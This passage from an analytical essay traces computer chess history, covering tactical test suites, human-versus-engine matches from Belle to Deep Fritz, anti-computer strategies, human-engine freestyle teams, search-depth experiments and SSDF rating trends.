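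One of the official answers also turned out to be flawed. In a position from a 1955 game, Black is supposed to advance a pawn to f5, opening the file in front of a rook. That answer stood for over 25 years, until computer analysis found a queen move for White that leaves Black struggling to survive. Kopec and Terrie kept the original answer for historical reasons. Eleven of Marsland's programs lost a point for choosing another move, though some of them may have been right. Leaving this position out changes the results very little. The 21 programs solved 46% of the other levers and 83% of the tactical positions.

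ChessBase's *IM Daniel Kopec dies at 62* (2016) considers the test no longer significant, but names six positions, all of them levers, as the toughest for computers.

### Larger sets of positions

Programmers could test tactics alone on a much larger set of positions, the 300 in *Win at Chess*, a 1945 collection by the chess writer Fred Reinfeld. Lang and Smith (1993) report in *A Test Suite for Chess Programs* that Deep Thought solved 297 out of a possible 299, which led to claims that the best computers had outgrown the set. Without scores for strong players under the same time limit, this result can't show that Deep Thought was better than people at these positions. Reinfeld had taken most of them from games between masters, so people had presumably found many of the solutions during play.

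Kevin Lang and Warren Smith of the NEC Research Institute built a set of 5,551 positions scanned from about 25 chess books, with separate files for combinations, positional play, planning, endgames and openings. They ran the free program GNU Chess on every position for one minute. GNU Chess had a rating of 2032 on an internet chess server in games at ordinary speed.

| Type of position | Solved | Share |
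|---|---|---|
| Reinfeld's *Win at Chess* | 212 of 300 | 71% |
| Larsen: find the combination | 68 of 100 | 68% |
| Very hard combinations | 8 of 50 | 16% |
| Larsen: find the plan | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| Medium-hard positional play | 84 of 327 | 26% |
| Hard positional play | 6 of 33 | 18% |

The first and last rows make GNU Chess look far better at tactics than at strategy, but its scores on the very hard combinations and the hard positional play make it look slightly worse at tactics. Comparing its tactical and strategic scores therefore means little without human scores.

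Bent Larsen, the Danish grandmaster whose book supplied two of the sets, guessed that masters would solve positions from one of them within 30 seconds 95% of the time if they knew there was a combination to find. The masters who tried these positions for Lang and Smith took about 150 seconds. Even so, GNU Chess's score of 68% in a minute is not evidence that it was better than masters at tactics in 1993, and Deep Thought's advantage over ordinary programs on such positions can't have come from something that all engines shared.

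Lang and Smith also gave GNU Chess 15 minutes per position instead of one on some of the sets. If search time grows sixfold with each ply, that is enough to search about one and a half plies deeper. With the extra time, GNU Chess solved 14 of 50 very hard combinations, up from 8. Its score rose from 21 to 22 out of 81 on hard positional play and planning together, and from 27 to 31 out of 63 on practical endgames.

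Lang and Smith describe this as a 75% improvement on tactics against 3.5% on everything else. This exaggerates the contrast because the first figure is a relative increase and the second is in percentage points. In percentage points, tactics improved by 12 and everything else by 3.5.

Scores on positional play and planning barely changed, as we would expect if search does little to replace strategic knowledge. But the numbers are small, and a bug made the program hang on three of the planning positions in the longer run and one in the shorter. The longer run also searched only one and a half plies deeper, and a much deeper search might have solved some of these positions, as it did Berliner's king-march endgame.

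## Matches: people against engines, and people with engines

Matches measure how well a player does over a whole game, not just on a single move as in test positions. People also played engines at several speeds, so the results show how much thinking time mattered. The main weaknesses of this evidence are that opponents and hardware kept changing and that the famous matches lasted eight games at most.

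### First wins at each speed

In blitz, each player has about five minutes for the whole game. The rapid games below allowed each player 25 minutes, and classical games about two hours for the first 40 moves. According to British Chess News (2020), in London in 1977 Michael Stean became the first grandmaster to lose a blitz game to a computer, playing against the program Chess 4.6.

| Speed | Win over a grandmaster | Win over the reigning world champion |
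|---|---|---|
| Blitz | 1977: Chess 4.6 beats Stean | 1992: Fritz beats Kasparov in informal games |
| Rapid | 1992 or earlier: Socrates wins three games at the Harvard Cup | 1994: Chess Genius beats Kasparov in London |
| Classical | 1988: HiTech beats Arnold Denker in a match, and Deep Thought beats Bent Larsen in a tournament | 1996: Deep Blue beats Kasparov in one game. 1997: it wins a match |

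Engines first beat a grandmaster in a classical game 11 years after they first beat one in a blitz game. They first beat the world champion at blitz in 1992 and in a classical game in 1996, a gap of only four years.

An engine could win a match without outplaying its opponent throughout, as HiTech did against Denker in 1988. HiTech, built at Carnegie Mellon University, had almost the same rating as Denker but won 3½–½. Berliner (1989), in *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match*, reports that Denker fought back to a drawn position in the second game and then blundered. Denker blundered again at a critical stage of the third game, and lost the fourth to a combination that began with a bishop sacrifice. Berliner, who led the HiTech project, noted that Denker was past the peak at which he had earned the grandmaster title.

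An engine's first win against a top player comes well before it is that player's equal, because even a much weaker player wins occasionally. Kasparov lost four blitz games to Fritz in 1992 but still came out ahead, though sources disagree about the margin. ChessBase's *Thirty Years Happy Birthday Fritz 2* (2021) says that he played about 35 games. If he won the other 31, he performed about 356 rating points better than the program. *Some results of computers before 1998* (Young, 2004) gives six wins for Kasparov, four losses and a draw on the same occasion, which would make the difference only 64 points.

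Two years later, Fritz 3 was close to the top players in blitz. It played 17 grandmasters in Munich, beat nine of them, including Kasparov, and tied with him for first place with a performance rating of over 2800. Kasparov then spent a half-hour break planning how to beat it. By ChessBase's account, he let a win slip in the first playoff game and scored three wins and a draw in the rest. Fritz did far worse against one opponent who had worked out how to play against it than it had against the field.

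### Yearly scores, 1986 to 1997

In two series of tournaments, engines played more than one human opponent. The AEGON tournaments, held each year in The Hague, had equal numbers of people and engines. The Harvard Cup, in the United States, admitted only grandmasters as human players and used 25-minute games. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) covers the history of both.

| Year | AEGON: people–engines | Engines' share | Harvard Cup: people–engines | Engines' share |
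|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 41½–35½ | 46% | | |
| 1987 | 39½–38½ | 49% | | |
| 1988 | 53–43 | 45% | | |
| 1989 | 57½–23 | 29% | 13½–2½ | 16% |
| 1990 | 47–37 | 44% | | |
| 1991 | 74–46 | 38% | 12–4 | 25% |
| 1992 | 84–60 | 42% | 18–7 | 28% |
| 1993 | 93½–98½ | 51% | 27–9 | 25% |
| 1994 | 114–114 | 50% | 29½–18½ | 39% |
| 1995 | 132–155 | 54% | 23½–12½ | 35% |
| 1996 | 137½–162½ | 54% | | |
| 1997 | 148½–151½ | 51% | | |

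The engines' share at AEGON barely rose in a decade, but it is a poor measure of their improvement because the human field changed. Most of the early human players were local, some of them specialists in beating computers, and later fields included grandmasters in or near the world's top ten. Müller and Schaeffer warn that the line-ups varied too much to compare results from year to year.

The Harvard Cup is easier to interpret. The engines' results put them 293 rating points behind the grandmasters in 1989, 191 behind in 1991 and 110 behind in 1995. Progress seems to have slowed after 1991, as the forecasting claim predicts, but the early events had only 16 games each. If the engines had won one of the games they lost in 1991, that year's deficit would have been 137 points. The strongest special-purpose machines also stopped entering after 1989, so later teams of ordinary microcomputers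 had to make up for their absence.

Some people did much better than the human average. Yasser Seirawan won all six of his games at AEGON in 1996, and Yona Kosashvili did the same in 1997, while the best engine scored 4½ in both years. One reason is that the people, who ranged from local players to grandmasters, varied more in strength than the engines. Another may be that some people had learned how to play against computers.

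### Why fast play favoured the engines

At 160,000 positions a second, Belle would search between nine and ten plies deep with three minutes a move. In a five-minute game lasting 40 moves, it would have 7.5 seconds a move, a twenty-fourth as long, but would still search almost eight plies deep. Blitz would therefore shorten its search by fewer than two plies, and it could still find a combination three or four moves long.

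Blitz weakens people more than engines. A strong player may see at a glance that a bishop will be trapped, but must still check the lines one at a time, and blitz leaves time for only a few. Hurrying therefore leads to more of the mistakes that engines are best at punishing.

One match in 1998 kept the players the same and varied the speed. The program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, 5–3:

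| Time for each player | Games | Rebel–Anand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, plus 5 seconds a move | 4 | 3–1 |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 1½–½ |
| Two hours for 40 moves, then one more hour | 2 | ½–1½ |

Two classical games are weak evidence by themselves, but the direction of their results agrees with the dates of the first wins and with the 1986 experiment, in which programs matched experts on 30-second positions and failed almost completely on four-minute ones.

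Blitz still tests strategy as well as tactics. People plan less well when hurried, and an engine can lose a blitz game through bad strategy, as Fritz did in the Munich playoff. The blitz results show that engines were ahead when time was short. To infer that they were ahead at tactics, we also have to assume that hurrying harms people's calculation more than their judgement.

### When both sides have days to think

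In correspondence chess, players may have days for each move. Writers on AI forecasting have disagreed about how extra time affected engines, partly because they have been discussing two different comparisons.

One claim is that engines on home computers in 1997 could have matched the best people if the engines alone had been given hundreds or thousands of times as long to think. If so, only their slowness kept them from being superhuman. This is compatible with the other claim, that people gained more than engines when both had more time.

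The search arithmetic supports the second claim for engines of that period. A full day is 480 times as long as three minutes, but it lets a full search look only about 3½ plies deeper, still far too shallow to reach a pawn weakness that matters in thirty moves. A person with a day can move the pieces on a board, keep notes, follow one promising line very deeply and check it again for oversights. That removes many of the blunders from which engines got their points. International Master Mike Valvo beat Deep Thought in a postal game, although it had beaten grandmasters at ordinary speed.

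A selective engine gains more, since at a growth factor of 2 per ply the same day of search adds nearly nine plies. But memory could limit the benefit. Young notes that most computers at AEGON in 1996 had 16 megabytes of memory. Once its memory is full, an engine can't keep storing the results of a longer search.

The first claim is trivially true if time is unlimited, but we can learn little from it about 1997 unless someone can show how much time a home computer would have needed. The first wins, the Rebel match and the Valvo game all suggest that people made better use of extra time than engines did in the 1980s and 1990s.

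### A game of anti-computer chess

Once engines were beating grandmasters, strong players began to study their games for weaknesses. Müller and Schaeffer list several from the early 1990s:

- closed positions, in which the pawns block one another
- sacrifices of material for a lasting advantage
- many endgames
- pieces trapped for good, which the engine still counted at full value
- quiet positions with nothing to attack

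Darryl Johansen, an Australian master rated 2465, exploited closed positions against Deep Thought at an AI conference in Sydney in 1991. On move 7 he pushed a pawn to d5, although White's pieces were not especially well placed to support it. The push would block the centre and leave no short tactics for the engine to find.

Müller and Schaeffer explain that Black's only active plan in such a position was to advance the f-pawn. Deep Thought left a knight in front of that pawn, on f6. It moved its other knight to c5, where a White pawn immediately drove the knight back to d7. Deep Thought then moved the f6 knight to g8 and, on the next move, back to f6.

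Meanwhile Johansen advanced pawns on the other side of the board and brought a knight to b6. He won a pawn on move 28, which left his own pawn on d5 with no Black pawn in its way. Deep Thought's programmers resigned after move 37, when that pawn was about to win more material.

Johansen first won material 42 plies after pushing the pawn to d5. He didn't calculate that far ahead either. He knew what kind of position he wanted and improved the placement of his pieces until he could win material, while Deep Thought played moves that lost nothing within its search but didn't improve its position.

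David Bronstein, who had once played a match for the world championship, would give up a pawn so that the engine's evaluation showed an advantage, and then attack its king. He lost to HiTech in 24 moves in 1990, but scored 11½ out of 12 across the 1992 and 1993 AEGON tournaments, when he was nearly 70.

But anti-computer play wasn't reliable. At AEGON in 1995, grandmaster Susan Polgar reached an endgame, supposedly an engine weakness, and lost it to MChess Pro. International Master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978 with a 3½–1½ victory over Chess 4.7. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz 4–0 by playing quietly and waiting for it to weaken its own position. Five years later he lost 0–4 to Deep Thought. Levy played all three matches, so a change of human opponent can't explain the reversal.

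### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Deep Blue won the first game of the 1996 match with the pawn sacrifice that Kasparov had mistaken for strategic judgement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Beats World Chess Champion*, Kasparov used all but five minutes of his two hours, while Deep Blue used 70 minutes. Kasparov then won games 2, 5 and 6, drew games 3 and 4, and won the match 4–2.

The sixth game resembled Johansen's. Kasparov gained space slowly, without needing to win any material, and Deep Blue made no useful plan. By the end, its pieces were crowded into one corner and it could do little except move its king back and forth.

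An improved Deep Blue lost the first game of the May 1997 rematch but won the match 3½–2½. The second game contained both surprisingly good judgement and a missed tactic. Deep Blue could have won two pawns with a queen move, but this would have given Kasparov active play. Instead, it exchanged a pair of pawns and placed a bishop on e4, which kept Kasparov's position under control. Kasparov thought this too sophisticated for a computer and suspected that a person had intervened, which IBM denied.

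Near the end, Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square. Later analysis indicated that this allowed Kasparov to force a draw by perpetual check (an endless series of checks), but he didn't see it and resigned.

The next three games were drawn, and the opening decided the sixth. ChessBase's *25 years ago* explains that Kasparov chose a line considered bad if White was willing to sacrifice material. Deep Blue had the sacrifice stored in its opening preparation, played it and won quickly. Its only other win came when Kasparov resigned a drawn position.

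The score alone is weak evidence of who was stronger. If two equal players draw half their games, one of them will win a six-game match by at least this margin 77% of the time.

### Kramnik against Deep Fritz

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the title from Kasparov in 2000, played an eight-game match against Deep Fritz in Bahrain in 2002. The terms were generous to Kramnik. He received a copy of the program months in advance, and its programmers could not change it afterwards. He could also adjourn long games overnight and analyse them with the program.

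After a draw in the first game, Kramnik won games 2 and 3 with slow play, building long-term advantages that Fritz didn't detect in time. He led 3–1 after four games. He lost game 5 after losing a piece to a simple oversight. In game 6 he had a good position but sacrificed a piece to attack Fritz's king, which gave Fritz the kind of problem it handled best. Fritz defended accurately, and Kramnik resigned in a position that was probably a draw, according to later analysis. The last two games were drawn, and the match ended 4–4.

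Within one match, the same person beat the engine through strategy and lost to it through tactics. This fits the historical claim, although only four of the eight games were decisive.

Kramnik played Deep Fritz again in Bonn in 2006 and lost 2–4, with four draws. He kept the first five games quiet, and some commentators thought he missed a win in the first. In the second he overlooked a checkmate in one move. Needing a win in the last game, he chose a sharper opening and lost badly.

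Kramnik had won two games through slow play in 2002 but won none that way in 2006. The blunder also shows that an engine can win a match without better judgement. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, Kasparov said that machines have a steady hand and that people can't sustain the vigilance needed to play them.

### Dating the crossing

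AI Impacts counts 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, for chess engines to go from beginner to superhuman level. The starting date comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a program rated about 800 in 1957. AI Impacts found no source for that rating. The period ends in 2006 because the engine Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list that year, above both Kasparov's 2851 and the record Carlsen set later. AI Impacts doesn't use 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning a match doesn't establish that Deep Blue had the higher rating.

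Kramnik, who wrote the foreword to *Man Versus Machine*, agrees that the 1997 result was misleading. While preparing for his first match with Deep Fritz, he went through the 1997 games with Fritz running on a laptop. In positions that needed deep calculation, Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten, and its positional decisions were usually slightly better than Deep Blue's. Kramnik is convinced that Kasparov was still a much stronger player than Deep Blue.

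There is still a good case for 1997. It is clearly the year a machine could first beat the best person in a match under tournament conditions. The Swedish list, by contrast, relies heavily on games between engines, and it tests programs on ordinary computers. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, said its speed had put it several years ahead of PCs, so the date for the best machine of any kind should be earlier than the date for home computers.

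Match results provide a check on the later date:

| Year | Event | Result for the engines |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Deep Junior against nine grandmasters in Dortmund | 4½–4½ |
| 2003 | Deep Junior against Kasparov | 3–3 |
| 2003 | X3D Fritz against Kasparov | 2–2 |
| 2004 | Three engines against three grandmasters in Bilbao | 8½–3½ |
| 2005 | Hydra against Michael Adams, ranked seventh in the world | 5½–½ |
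| 2005 | Three engines against three former FIDE champions in Bilbao | 8–4 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz against Kramnik | 4–2 |

The engines' combined results in the two Bilbao events imply a lead of about 137 rating points over their opponents. Ruslan Ponomariov's win against Fritz there in November 2005 is the last known win by a person against a top engine under normal tournament conditions. Engines were therefore probably clearly ahead from around 2006, though Hydra, which ran on special hardware, may have been ahead a little earlier. Kramnik estimates that people and engines were close for 10 to 15 years, and thinks people had no chance by about 2010.

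### How long was "long before"?

The date when engines passed the best people at tactics is harder to establish. One clue comes from 1995, when Kramnik was helping Kasparov prepare for a world championship match and they used computers mainly to check their analysis for blunders. Kramnik recalls that the programs played quite weakly but still caught tactical mistakes, sometimes Kasparov's, though players may concentrate less in analysis than in a game.

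If home computers had passed the best players at short tactics by 1995 and passed them overall in 2006, the gap was at least 11 years. Deep Thought's test results suggest that special-purpose machines passed the best players at tactics around 1989. They passed them overall in 1997 if that year's match counts, or a few years later if Kramnik is right about the match, so the gap was eight years or somewhat more.

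A fair estimate of the gap is about a decade, perhaps 15 years. Counting from Belle in 1983 would make it more than 20 years, but that would compare engines with two different groups of people. Belle outscored people of about its own rating, while the engines of 2006 overtook the best players in the world. gjm's "long before" is reasonable, though the gap is only a small part of AI Impacts' 49 years.

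Match records can't establish whether engines gained on people more slowly during that decade. In a 2005 interview, Campbell recalled that people kept predicting progress would tail off, first at a rating of about 2200, then at 2400 and 2500, and that engines passed each level. But Campbell also thought that engine ratings were by then rising more slowly.

The predictions may have failed partly because the engines' strategy improved. Müller and Schaeffer report that the programmers of the 1990s microcomputers refined their search but put most of their work into chess knowledge, including separate rules for different endgames and patterns for the middlegame. The plateau in the model of tactical and strategic errors appears only if nobody adds such knowledge.

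### People playing with engines

A person who loses to an engine can still be useful as its partner. If the two together beat the same engine playing alone, with equal hardware and time, the person must still have some advantage that matches against engines no longer show.

Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player uses an engine, in León, Spain, in June 1998. He and Veselin Topalov each had a computer running Fritz 5 and an hour per game, and they drew their six-game match 3–3. Because both sides had the same help, the match did not test whether a player with an engine was better than an engine alone.

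Freestyle tournaments tested that more directly by letting people team up with each other and with any number of computers. In an essay quoted in Hear Ye's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov wrote that teams dominated even the strongest computers in the 2005 event. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it, although strong grandmasters had also entered with computers.

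In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) compared the quality of moves in three later freestyle finals, from 2007 and 2008, with that in games between seven leading engines of the same period. They used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate the alternatives in each position. A statistical model then estimated a rating from how often players chose the best move and how much worse their other choices were. The table gives these estimates, with 95% ranges in brackets.

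| Players | All moves after the opening | Up to move 60 only |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
| Human-engine teams, 2007–08 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

The teams were rated 121 points above the engines of their time, enough for an expected score of about 67%. Counting only the moves up to move 60 cuts the lead to 56 points, or an expected score of 58%, because the engines' games were longer and their late moves lowered their ratings. Regan and colleagues still consider the difference real, though not statistically overwhelming.

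By 2013, engines alone had almost caught up with the teams of 2007–08, and the remaining difference was within the margin of error. This doesn't show how a team using 2013 engines would have done, but in a preliminary analysis of a freestyle tournament in early 2014, Regan and colleagues found that teams played no better overall than engines alone. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine finished first and the best team third.

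At ordinary speeds, the advantage seems to have vanished between 2008 and about 2014, though it probably lasted longer in slow games. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013), passed on a suggestion that people no longer helped at 90 minutes a game but still did at a day per move. In Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018), he concluded that the age of such teams seemed to be over for now.

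The usual explanation for the teams' success is that people supplied the strategic judgement that engines lacked. If so, engines that were already better than any person at whole games were still worse than people at part of the task for several more years. The finals offer some support, since the best teams looked for moves that suited their own plans rather than simply playing an engine's first choice. They also steered towards forcing positions, where one move was clearly best, more than engines did by themselves.

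But the best teams also used several engines. Different programs make different mistakes, so a disagreement between them is a sign that the position needs more study. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing* lists comparing programs, directing the engine's time to the right moves, and setting traps in the opening among the things people contributed. Much of this is skill at managing computers, which would help explain how two amateurs could finish ahead of grandmasters. A program could do some of it too, for example by searching longer whenever two engines disagree.

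Part of the 56-point lead may also have come from more computing power. The engines in Regan's comparison each ran on a single processor core, whereas freestyle teams could use as many computers as they liked. The fairest test would give the same engines and hardware to a team and to a program that chooses between the engines automatically. The freestyle results show that people with computers outplayed single engines until about 2008, but without such a test we can't tell how much of the advantage came from human chess judgement.

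## Engine experiments: how much strength extra search buys

A programmer can isolate the effect of deeper search by playing copies of one engine against each other at different depths. If the error-cost model is right, each extra ply should add fewer rating points than the one before.

### Belle against Belle

Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon, ran the best-known early experiments of this kind. In the first, copies of Belle searching 3 to 8 plies each played 20 games against the copy one ply deeper. The 3-ply copy scored 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply copy, which puts the deeper one 241 rating points ahead. The 4-ply copy scored 5½ against the 5-ply copy, a difference of 168. The average gain over the whole range was 246 rating points per ply.

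This agreed with Monty Newborn's rule of thumb that doubling an engine's speed adds 100 rating points. If each ply takes 5.5 times as much work as the last, searching one ply deeper in the same time requires about two and a half doublings and should add about 250 points.

Thompson and Condon then had copies of Belle searching 4 to 9 plies play one another, with 20 games per pairing. The average gain was 217 points, and Regan notes that returns diminished beyond a depth of 7. In a 2005 interview, Thompson recalled that the curve seemed to be approaching a limit, but Belle was still on the steep part, so nobody could tell where it would level off. At the time of the experiments, he roughly estimated that 12 or 13 plies would be enough to compete for the world title, which is about the depth Deep Blue later reached.

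Other programmers repeated the experiment with their own engines:

| Engine | Published | Depths in plies | Average gain per ply | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, first experiment | 1982 | 3–8 | 246 | 20 |
| Belle, second experiment | 1983 | 4–9 | 217 | 20 |
| HiTech | 1990 | 4–9 | 195 | 16 |
| LoTech | 1990 | 4–9 | 232 | 16 |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 4–9 | 228 | 20 |
| The Turk | 1997 | 3–9 | 200 | 80 |

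The averages agree well, but they can't show whether the gain shrinks with depth, and the individual matches were too short to settle it. If the deeper copy scores 75% over 20 games with no draws, the 95% range for its true score is 56% to 94%, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 to 480 rating points. That range is too wide to reveal a fall from 250 points per ply to 150.

The experimenters disagreed about whether deeper search brings diminishing returns. In a 1996 newsgroup thread, Andreas Junghanns, who wrote the chess engine The Turk, pointed out that Thompson read the later Belle results as a sign of diminishing returns, while a thesis on the engine Zugzwang concluded that there were none. Junghanns thought the published results were all too noisy to settle it. His group at Alberta had found clear diminishing returns in checkers and Othello. In chess, their data supported no conclusion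 when measured by winning percentages or Elo ratings, and they found statistically significant evidence of diminishing returns only with other measures.

A few years later, copies of the engine Fritz played matches of 3,000 games, searching up to 12 plies deep. Playing that many games reduced the margin of error on each score to less than two percentage points. A statistical reanalysis found somewhat stronger evidence for diminishing returns than the original analysis had.

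### HiTech with its knowledge removed

Berliner and colleagues varied chess knowledge as well as search depth. They removed most of the knowledge from HiTech's evaluation and called the result LoTech. They tested six versions of each program, with search depths from 4 to 9 plies. Every pair of the twelve versions played 16 games, for a total of 1,056.

LoTech gained an average of 232 points from each extra ply and HiTech 195, so LoTech made up about 185 points over the five steps. Search seems to have replaced some of the knowledge LoTech lacked. If search and knowledge were complements, HiTech should have gained more per ply, because good judgement would make deep search more useful.

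Berliner and colleagues were more pessimistic. In a passage that Regan quotes, they wrote that small increases in search depth can't close a knowledge gap beyond a certain size. They also complained that projections had repeatedly overestimated the gains from deeper search. Their conclusion can be reconciled with the averages. If one program leads another by 200 points when both search to the same depth, the weaker one would need more than five extra plies to catch up at 37 points per ply, and five plies require about 12 doublings of speed.

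There is some confusion about what the experiment found. In the thread that Uski started, Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, recalled that extra depth had helped HiTech more than LoTech, particularly at the last step, but admitted he did not have the paper at hand. Junghanns would have drawn no conclusion from 16-game matches, especially as one crucial data point was an estimate and another looked like an anomaly. But Junghanns's own experiments pointed the same way as the averages, with less knowledgeable programs gaining more from search and seeing their returns diminish later.

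### Modern engines at much greater depths

Diogo Ferreira's 2013 study of about 24,000 games used the engine Houdini at fixed depths from 6 to 20 plies and estimated a gain of roughly 66 rating points per ply, about a third of what the early experiments had found. Much of that difference comes from pruning. A modern engine discards so many moves that searching one ply deeper only about doubles its work, whereas an extra ply took Belle two and a half doublings. Belle gained nearly 100 points per doubling and Houdini perhaps 60 or 70. Ferreira's figure is also an average over 14 plies, so it doesn't show whether the gains shrank as depth increased.

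Another experiment, with a later version, Houdini 3, shows the flattening directly. It set different limits on how many positions the engine could examine per move, and at each limit played the engine against a copy allowed half as many.

| Positions per move | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 303 |
| 16,000 | 237 |
| 64,000 | 179 |
| 256,000 | 136 |
| 1 million | 115 |
| 4 million | 79 |

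The gain from each doubling of search declines steadily and by a large amount. In a similar test of Stockfish 8, doubling the thinking time from 45 to 90 seconds a game added only 14 points, though the test included just 100 games. Stockfish's gains fell below 70 points per doubling at about 1 million positions per move and Houdini's at about 4 million, so the pattern of decline depends on the engine.

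The Houdini experiment kept the software fixed, as the error-cost model does, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with what programmers saw on real computers. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) wrote in about 1995 that doubling the clock speed was still worth about 70 points, as it had been ten years earlier, although the programs had become much stronger. But each generation brought new software as well as faster chips, and better software can move an engine back onto a steeper part of the curve.

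### Three explanations for the flattening

The explanation for diminishing returns that matters for the forecasting claim is that the engine runs out of errors to correct. As search deepens, fewer of its moves have a refutation just beyond its search depth, so searching one ply deeper corrects fewer mistakes. But the experimenters didn't count tactical and strategic errors separately, so their results can't show which kind remained at the greatest depths.

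Draws are another possible explanation. As both copies approach perfect play, they draw more of their games, and the Elo formula gives a small rating difference when most games are drawn, even if only one side ever wins. Suppose the deeper copy never loses. If it wins 40% of the games and draws the rest, it scores 70% and is rated 147 points higher. If it wins 10% and draws the rest, it is rated only 35 points higher.

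Regan turns this into an argument for a ceiling on chess ratings. Suppose today's best engine could draw a fraction $d$ of its games against any opponent at all, including a perfect one. The opponent then scores at most $1 - d/2$, so its rating can exceed the engine's by no more than

$$x = 400 \log_{10}\frac{2-d}{d}$$

The limit is 191 points for $d$ = 50% and 70 points for $d$ = 80%. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, guesses that the ceiling is near 4000, reasoning that chess is essentially a draw and a sufficiently strong player can always steer for a draw. In reply, a reader estimated 3700 to 3800 by extrapolating from the rising share of draws in engine games.

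Draws probably account for much of the flattening in today's strongest engines, but they can't explain why it began at much lower ratings. If Houdini 3 was rated about 3200 at 4 million positions per move, it was rated around 2500 at 64,000 positions, where the gain per doubling had already fallen from 303 points to 179. Belle's returns began to diminish at master level or below. Both engines were far from perfect play at those levels, so the first explanation fits the early part of the decline better.

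Third, some of the apparent limits may come from the curve people chose to fit. In the thread Uski started, John Stanback assumed that a PC program rated 2200 gained 70 points from its first doubling of speed and 10% less from each one after that. The gains then add up to at most 70/0.1 = 700 points, so the program could never pass 2900 however fast it ran. Stanback's table put Deep Blue, 16 doublings faster, at 2763, which suggested it would have a hard time against Kasparov. With a constant 70 points per doubling, the rating would have been 3320. Another participant fitted the square root of the depth, a curve that flattens but has no ceiling. Over the few plies that anyone could test in 1996, all three curves look much alike.

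### How much came from hardware

Real engines improved through faster computers and better programs at the same time. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tries to separate the two effects by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor became about eight times as fast for chess over those years. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing power added 189 rating points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a list that tests many engines against each other, and 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests of new versions against old ones. By the post's estimate, computing power therefore accounts for 30 to 50% of the progress and better algorithms for the rest.

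That calculation treats the 631 points as the total gain, but they probably measure software alone, because tests of a new version against an old one normally give both the same hardware. Adding the 189 points from hardware to the total would make hardware's share 23%. Another result from the same experiment avoids this problem. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, so software was worth five doublings. Hardware was worth three, which makes its share three eighths, or 38%. All the games were played at 30 seconds or less, and the split may be different at tournament speed.

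An older match also shows how much software can matter. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, set a 2014 engine running on a smartphone against a top 2006 engine on a computer 50 times as fast. Silver wanted to test two strong players' view that faster computers explained all the progress of the previous decade. According to Regan, the phone won easily, so eight years of programming had added more strength than five and a half doublings of speed.

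Better software includes better search as well as better evaluation, so none of this says how much of the improvement was strategic.

### The straight line on the Swedish list

SSDF has published engine ratings since 1984. By its own account, volunteers tested programs at home, usually in 20-game matches at three minutes a move, and had played over 40,000 games by the end of 1994. Its ratings are the most consistent record of engine strength for the period.

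AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the top rating on the SSDF list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. Assuming a linear trend, it found one notable jump, in 2008, equal to about four years of normal progress. That year, SSDF moved some programs to a much faster computer just as a new version of Rybka took the lead. Two other rating lists with unchanged hardware also showed a large jump at about that time, so the faster computer and the new Rybka probably both contributed.

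Ratings would rise in a straight line over time if each doubling of computing power added the same number of points and doublings came at a steady rate. In *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, the chess statistician Jeff Sonas (2003) estimated from the list that hardware added about 40 points a year and software about 30. At 70 points per doubling, 40 points a year implies that speed doubled every 21 months, a plausible rate for the time. Progress was steady over time, even though each 70 points took twice as much additional computing power as the previous 70.

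The line doesn't rule out a gentle bend, because AI Impacts was looking for sudden jumps and assumed linearity without testing it. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) read the same list differently in *Computers and chess masters*, describing rapid improvement until the early or mid-2000s, a jump, a few years of relative stagnation, and then small, steady gains. Slower hardware progress could explain part of that pattern. An eightfold increase in the eight years to 2021 means one doubling every 32 months instead of every 21.

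The rate of improvement on the list doesn't visibly change around 1989 to 1995, when engines were probably passing the best people at short tactics. But the list mostly records games between engines, and an engine can rise on it without improving as much against people.

### Did the gains carry over to people?

SSDF originally tied its ratings to the human scale with several hundred tournament games against Swedish players. As the engines improved, it kept finding that the list was too high. The Chess Programming Wiki records these corrections:

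| Year | Change to the whole list |
|---|---|
| 1985 | −49, then −23 |
| 1986 | −17 to −22 |
| 1987 | −3 |
| 1988 | −18 |
| 1989 | −70 |
| 2000 | −100 |

Every correction lowered the ratings, by about 280 points in total. Thoralf Karlsson, the association's chairman, explained the last one in a statement that Sonas reprints. The level of the list hadn't changed since 1991 and was based on 337 games against Swedish players from 1987 to 1991. By 2000 the best programs were clearly doing worse against people than their ratings predicted. Karlsson didn't know whether the cause was a difference between Swedish and international ratings, people learning how to play against engines, or ratings tending to spread out when engines mostly play each other.

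If the top of the list rose by 50 to 70 points a year from 1991 to 2000, it gained 450 to 630 points. The correction implies that about 100 of those points were excess, so roughly four fifths of the gain carried over to games against people. However, the new calibration used only about 100 games, against opponents with an average rating below 2400.

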